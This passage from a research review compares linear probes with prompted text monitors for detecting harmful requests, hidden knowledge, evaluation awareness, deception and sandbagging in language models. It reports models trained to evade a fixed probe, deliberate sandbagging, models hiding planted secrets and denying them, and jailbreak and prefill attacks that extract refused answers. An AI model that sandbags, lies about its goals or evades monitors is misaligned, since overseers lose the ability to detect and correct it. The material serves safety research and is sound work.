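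As with vulnerable code, the probes ranked most pairs correctly (83% to 93%), but no single threshold separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Choosing a new threshold on matched pairs still left an average error of 23% to 33%. Probes trained on matched pairs could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the three models where Schwarz tried this. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original training data had led the probes to learn a direction that mostly tracked the topic. Classifiers that used only the words also got worse on the matched pairs, so the problem is not specific to activations.

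### Reusing a probe on a new model

A company that replaces its chatbot would like to reuse its probe on the new one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, which uses alarming words in both safe and unsafe prompts. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person.

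The probes kept most of their accuracy even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench.

A simple model explains why a rotation of this size does little harm. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, turning the direction by an angle θ leaves the probe with a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes did better on the DeepSeek-based successors, where they kept 88% to 98% of the distance. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's direction, where it has no effect on the score.

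The threshold was a bigger problem. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. On the DeepSeek-based successors, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, which suggests a company would have to reset the threshold for each new model. A threshold chosen on one dataset also failed on another. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

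The probes' AUC advantage over a classifier that saw only the text also shrank, from 0.15–0.20 on XSTest to 0.03–0.20 on OR-Bench. Because the study covers four families of open models, and Tsatsos fed them plain text without the usual chat format, a company should test its own probe on the successor model.

Reusing a probe on a successor model is riskier if the developer trained the successor to lower that probe's score. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a fixed probe soon learned to evade it while remaining harmful, but newly trained probes could still detect the harm.

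A probe design that works for one behaviour doesn't reliably work for another either. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for high-stakes situations, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They tested each probe on a different kind of data from its training set. The best layer and way to combine tokens depended on the behaviour. For high-stakes situations and deception, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of means was better for steering, but the reverse was true for sycophancy.

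### Asking a question before reading the probe

Prompting and probing also work together on risky requests. Tillman and Mossing found that adding a question about the category improved their probes. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity examined which part of such a question matters. They added a 29-token instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by naming the input's class, and read the probe at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the reply.

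Training used 12 of the 13 datasets, and testing used the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised the AUC by 3.8 points when the classes were "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points when they were just "A" and "B". An unrelated sentence about the ocean had no effect. The AUC gain therefore came almost entirely from asking the model to classify, rather than from telling it what to look for. Naming the real classes did help at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which matters more than AUC for monitoring.

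The method helps some models more than others. Gemma-4-12B gained about 3 points, but the unrelated sentence also produced a gain of 1.3. Qwen3.5-9B gained about 1 point or less, probably because its probe already scored near the maximum. On Llama, an instruction to classify messages by length lowered the AUC by 1.6 points, so a company should compare several wordings before using one.

### When a prompt is the better choice

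A prompted monitor is the better choice for a new policy. A company can describe a new type of request to block in a paragraph and start monitoring the same day, while a probe needs labelled examples. In these studies, those labels often came from a language model. GPT-4o labelled McKenzie and colleagues' data, and Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the scores of a fine-tuned Claude classifier.

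Prompting is also usually the better choice for users of a closed model, because they can't probe it. They could probe a separate open model instead, but that would require a full pass through it. For a few thousand conversations a day, the monitor's cost may not matter.

A monitor's prompt can also include facts missing from the conversation, such as whether the company has verified that the user is a security researcher. Schwarz argues that authorisation can change the right answer even when the request stays the same. A probe can use such a fact only if it is in the chatbot's input.

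Prompted monitors have their own weaknesses. McKenzie and colleagues found that the choice of prompt could change a small model's score considerably, and Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged twice as many harmless security questions as their best-window probe. A company with heavy traffic could begin with a prompted monitor and use its verdicts to train a probe. It should have people check a sample of those verdicts first, because the probe will also learn the monitor's mistakes.

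## Look for knowledge the model does not state

A monitor can find evidence of a risky request in the conversation, but a model may also know things it does not write. It may have stored a fact and still answer incorrectly, refuse to answer, or deny knowing the fact because its training rewarded the denial. In these cases, researchers need more than a transcript to establish what the model knows.

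### Facts a model can rank but doesn't write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For a question q, they pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer a′. If S is a score computed from the model, then

K(q) = share of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, a′)

This is within-pair ranking applied to many answers to one question instead of a function and its fix. External scores can use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score has a higher average K than every external score by a statistically significant margin.

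One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored six answers. For the logit readout, the model judged whether a proposed answer was correct, and the score is the probability it assigned to "True".

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Logit readout | Linear probe |
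|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly, of 8 | | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly but scores all six answers below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject the two correct answers as well. As with vulnerable code, ranking examples is easier than classifying each one.

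Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author, because such facts have one clear answer that is hard to guess. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to each question, and another model graded them. If the reference answer was not among them, the researchers added it. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that its activations were likely to differ between right and wrong answers.

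The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every kind of question. Its average K was 40% higher than the best external score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. The logit readout was always the best external score, so asking a model to check an answer recovers some of the knowledge it leaves out of its answers.

The definition compares the probe with every possible external score, but the study tried only three, with one wording of each question. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the logit readout had no examples. A better prompt might narrow the gap between them. If a prompt closed it, the gap would be better described as poor elicitation.

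For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was correct. For about one in eight of these questions (7% of the total), the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, even though the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Random scoring would rank the reference answer first this often if the model had produced only seven different wrong answers per question. It probably produced many more in 1,000 attempts at an obscure fact, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

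This kind of knowledge is hard to put to use. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers. Gekhman and colleagues did the same with 1,000, which raised accuracy from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but in practice users don't have that answer to add.

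### Answers a model refuses to give

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a refusal, to make three open chat models give a number. The numbers need not be true, since the study is about what the models would answer.

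They then gave the model a harmless sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country or occupation. A linear regression on the activations at the last token predicted the number the jailbreak had produced. For Gemma-2-9B, most correlations between the predicted numbers and the jailbreak's numbers were around 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. The two smaller models often reached about 0.6. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the layer that did best on the evaluation data.

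The activations for a country's name probably contain its wealth and region, and a regression can combine such facts into a good guess. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that the model has stored a number for each country. Activations from the jailbreak prompt usually gave better predictions, which suggests that the model works out part of its answer in response to that prompt.

Two further results make the case stronger. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base models, which do not refuse, and some of these probes also predicted the chat models' jailbroken answers. So chat training had left part of the information in the same form. They also had the chat models make up to 15,000 comparisons, for example between two countries, and converted the choices into a strength s for each item, using

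probability of choosing i over j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the strengths inferred from the models' comparisons, both for the IQ and for the share of women that the models attributed to occupations. The predictions therefore largely agree with other choices the models make, though the researchers had to jailbreak the models to get the comparisons too.

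In this study, the text-based method came first because the probes for chat models needed jailbroken answers as labels. Unlike that method, the probe can give a reading from a prompt that does not include the question.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Asking the model whether it is being tested is a poor way to learn whether it has noticed, because the question itself suggests a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions only in the probe's training data. One set of pairs asks Llama-3.3-70B whether it is aware of being evaluated, with "yes" as the answer in one version and "no" in the other. The average difference in activations between the two versions gives a direction, which the paper then applies to prompts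 that don't mention evaluation.

They built probes from six training sets at all 80 layers and kept the best layer for each set. On a benchmark of prompts from testing and from real use, the six probes had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.83. The probe they chose for later experiments reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They selected the layers on this same benchmark, so the probe's AUC on new prompts is probably a little lower.

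The probe may respond more to benchmark style than to any belief the model has about being tested. It rated some mathematics questions from real users as tests because they looked like benchmark problems. A word-frequency classifier would have been a stricter baseline than length.

Nguyen and colleagues also instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge. This deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, cut accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence to the prompt to make the model respond as if it were in real use recovered 83%, bringing accuracy to about 51%. They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many labelled components, few of which are active at once. The best feature recovered 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons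 recovered 22%, so some of these gains may come from disrupting the model.

Text clearly did better in that comparison. The result is only weak evidence about the probe, however, because the model was instructed to do badly and may not have needed to think about tests.

### Probes for deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Bajwa and Poesio reused the probe's training data, which they describe as 306 true facts, each shown to the model twice as its own reply. One system prompt describes the assistant as honest and the other describes it as deceptive. The reply omits the last five words of the fact, so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. Since the replies are identical, a difference in the model's activations should reflect the intention to deceive.

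Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B and averaged its scores over the tokens of a reply. They tested it on different situations, such as a model that hides insider trading from its manager. It caught at least 96% of deceptive replies, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the British government's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold for flagging a reply. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

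Parrack and colleagues (2025) studied whether access to activations adds anything over reading the transcript. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) lists that study among those where probes did at least as well as text monitors, but describes the comparisons overall as mixed.

Their own comparison is the most favourable to probes. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain a statement that contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript. They then tested the probes on agents that had a hidden side task besides the user's task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On one set of tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987 and the best text monitor reached 0.977.

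The AUCs are close, but the probes did much better at a strict threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on Qwen3.5-397B, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps the agent took after beginning the side task than a monitor running Kimi K3 did. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data, which a company could not do. They also withheld the agent's reasoning from the text monitors, because future models may not reason in readable text. A monitor that can read honest reasoning would have an easier task.

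### Contests with planted secrets

Researchers can be surer of what a model knows if they plant the knowledge themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret and deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows an instruction hidden in an encoded string, and one answers as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man). A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various methods.

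The most effective methods used only text. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues. Another method has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. With either method, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. Both methods mostly failed on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for it in another language worked better.

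The internal methods helped less. One, the logit lens, compares activations from a middle layer with the output vectors, as if the model were about to write its next word there. Another used a sparse autoencoder. Both usually improved the auditor's guesses. The same information taken from the original model mostly did not, so the signal came from the planted secret. But a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using it, and then its activations may not contain the secret.

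Planting can also make a secret too easy to find. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret whatever the topic, which made the internal methods look unrealistically good on the secret word.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a harder contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. A blue team had to identify those two. It first used transcripts, prompts and deception probes, and in a second phase it could also train the models. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging.

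| Model | What it was | First phase | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

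The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The scoring rules rewarded extreme figures, so the team probably overstated its confidence. Reading transcripts misled the team most clearly with Yew. Although it had the same small model as a trusted reference, it found Yew suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

Prompting was no better. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, so a successful prompt doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability.

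The deception probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. The probes also reacted to double negatives, a habit the red team had added to Baobab and Oak to trigger the probes. Taylor and colleagues did not let the red team train its models against probes, although such training can teach a model to evade a monitor.

Training the models worked best. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much they improved. Cedar scored even higher after this training than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Yew or on the hacking challenges, where Oak would have improved by about 35 points. Some honest models also improved, one of them by 10 points, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

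### Secrets that nobody planted for research

Some developers train their models to conceal information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. They wrote 90 questions with more than 1,500 reference facts and tested two Qwen3 models.

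Giving the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, brought out many more facts, and so did putting 16 truthful answers on other subjects before the question. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty worked best on the 8-billion-parameter model, raising the share of facts revealed over ten answers per question from 26% to 73%. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model.

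Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect the false answers. When they showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, its judgement was nearly as accurate as that of GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored in this way. Asking the model to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Linear probes did worse than the written judgement on the 32-billion-parameter model and about as well on the smaller one, with less computation. The probes were trained on pairs like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which are unrelated to China.

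### Does the probe detect lies or staging?

Almost all the deceptive examples in this work come from scenes that researchers set up, so a probe may learn to recognise the scene instead of the deception. This problem could be large, since Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation-awareness probe classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, along with 94% of prompts about sandbagging and 81% of prompts that cast the model as a character with a reason to lie. A deception probe that only detected staged situations would still do well on ordinary chat, the data Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to measure false alarms. Comparing deceptive replies with honest replies in the same scene is a stricter test.

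Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make the objection in full. Chughtai had also worked on the Apollo probe. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive, for three reasons:

- **Reflex.** A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may simply respond to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Such a reflex may have little in common internally with a plan to mislead.
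- **Role-play.** In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. It added descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who was likely to have written prompts of this kind, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
- **Changed beliefs.** When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to this under questioning. If the prompt has changed what the model believes about itself, the statement is false but not a lie.

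One alternative, used by Hollinsworth and colleagues, is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. This makes examples easier to collect, but Smith and colleagues point out that role-play and changed beliefs cause the same problems with falsehoods.

Evaluators can also check separately whether the model holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models with planted secrets and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. A model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reason in text before answering, and kept only examples where the reasoning mentioned the secret. They also tested some of the models in situations where nobody asked about the secret, and one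 that believed the user was a woman used feminine endings when translating a sentence into French.

They compared three detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie. "Unrelated questions" is a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions unrelated to the lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.

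| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors got much worse on trained lies, which supports the objection. The AUC of Apollo's probe fell less than its balanced accuracy, so part of its failure comes from a threshold chosen on ordinary chat. GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning as well as its answer, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of its advantage comes from the choice of examples, because Cooney and colleagues had removed those whose reasoning did not reveal the secret.

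Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of these model types and one they added. Their probes, trained on a different kind of lie, had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. But the logit readout after a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. Most of the improvement over the earlier detectors may therefore come from asking the question.

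The best evidence that the probe detects more than the subject of a conversation comes from the paper's own type of model. When the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With users on the free plan, it behaves normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, when the model had no goal to hide. A probe that reacted only to the subject of Bird Labs would have flagged the denials to both groups. However, an auditor who tested only the free version would not find the hidden goal.

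The probes failed on a model trained to do badly at mathematics (AUC 0.63). After the researchers put an example of the bad behaviour into the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. They conclude that without the example the model may not have believed that it had a hidden goal, and they checked this partly with activation oracles, the method that failed on vulnerable code. Their explanation is plausible, but it could be given for any lie that a probe misses. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection, so researchers can test a detector only on lies that another method can already expose.
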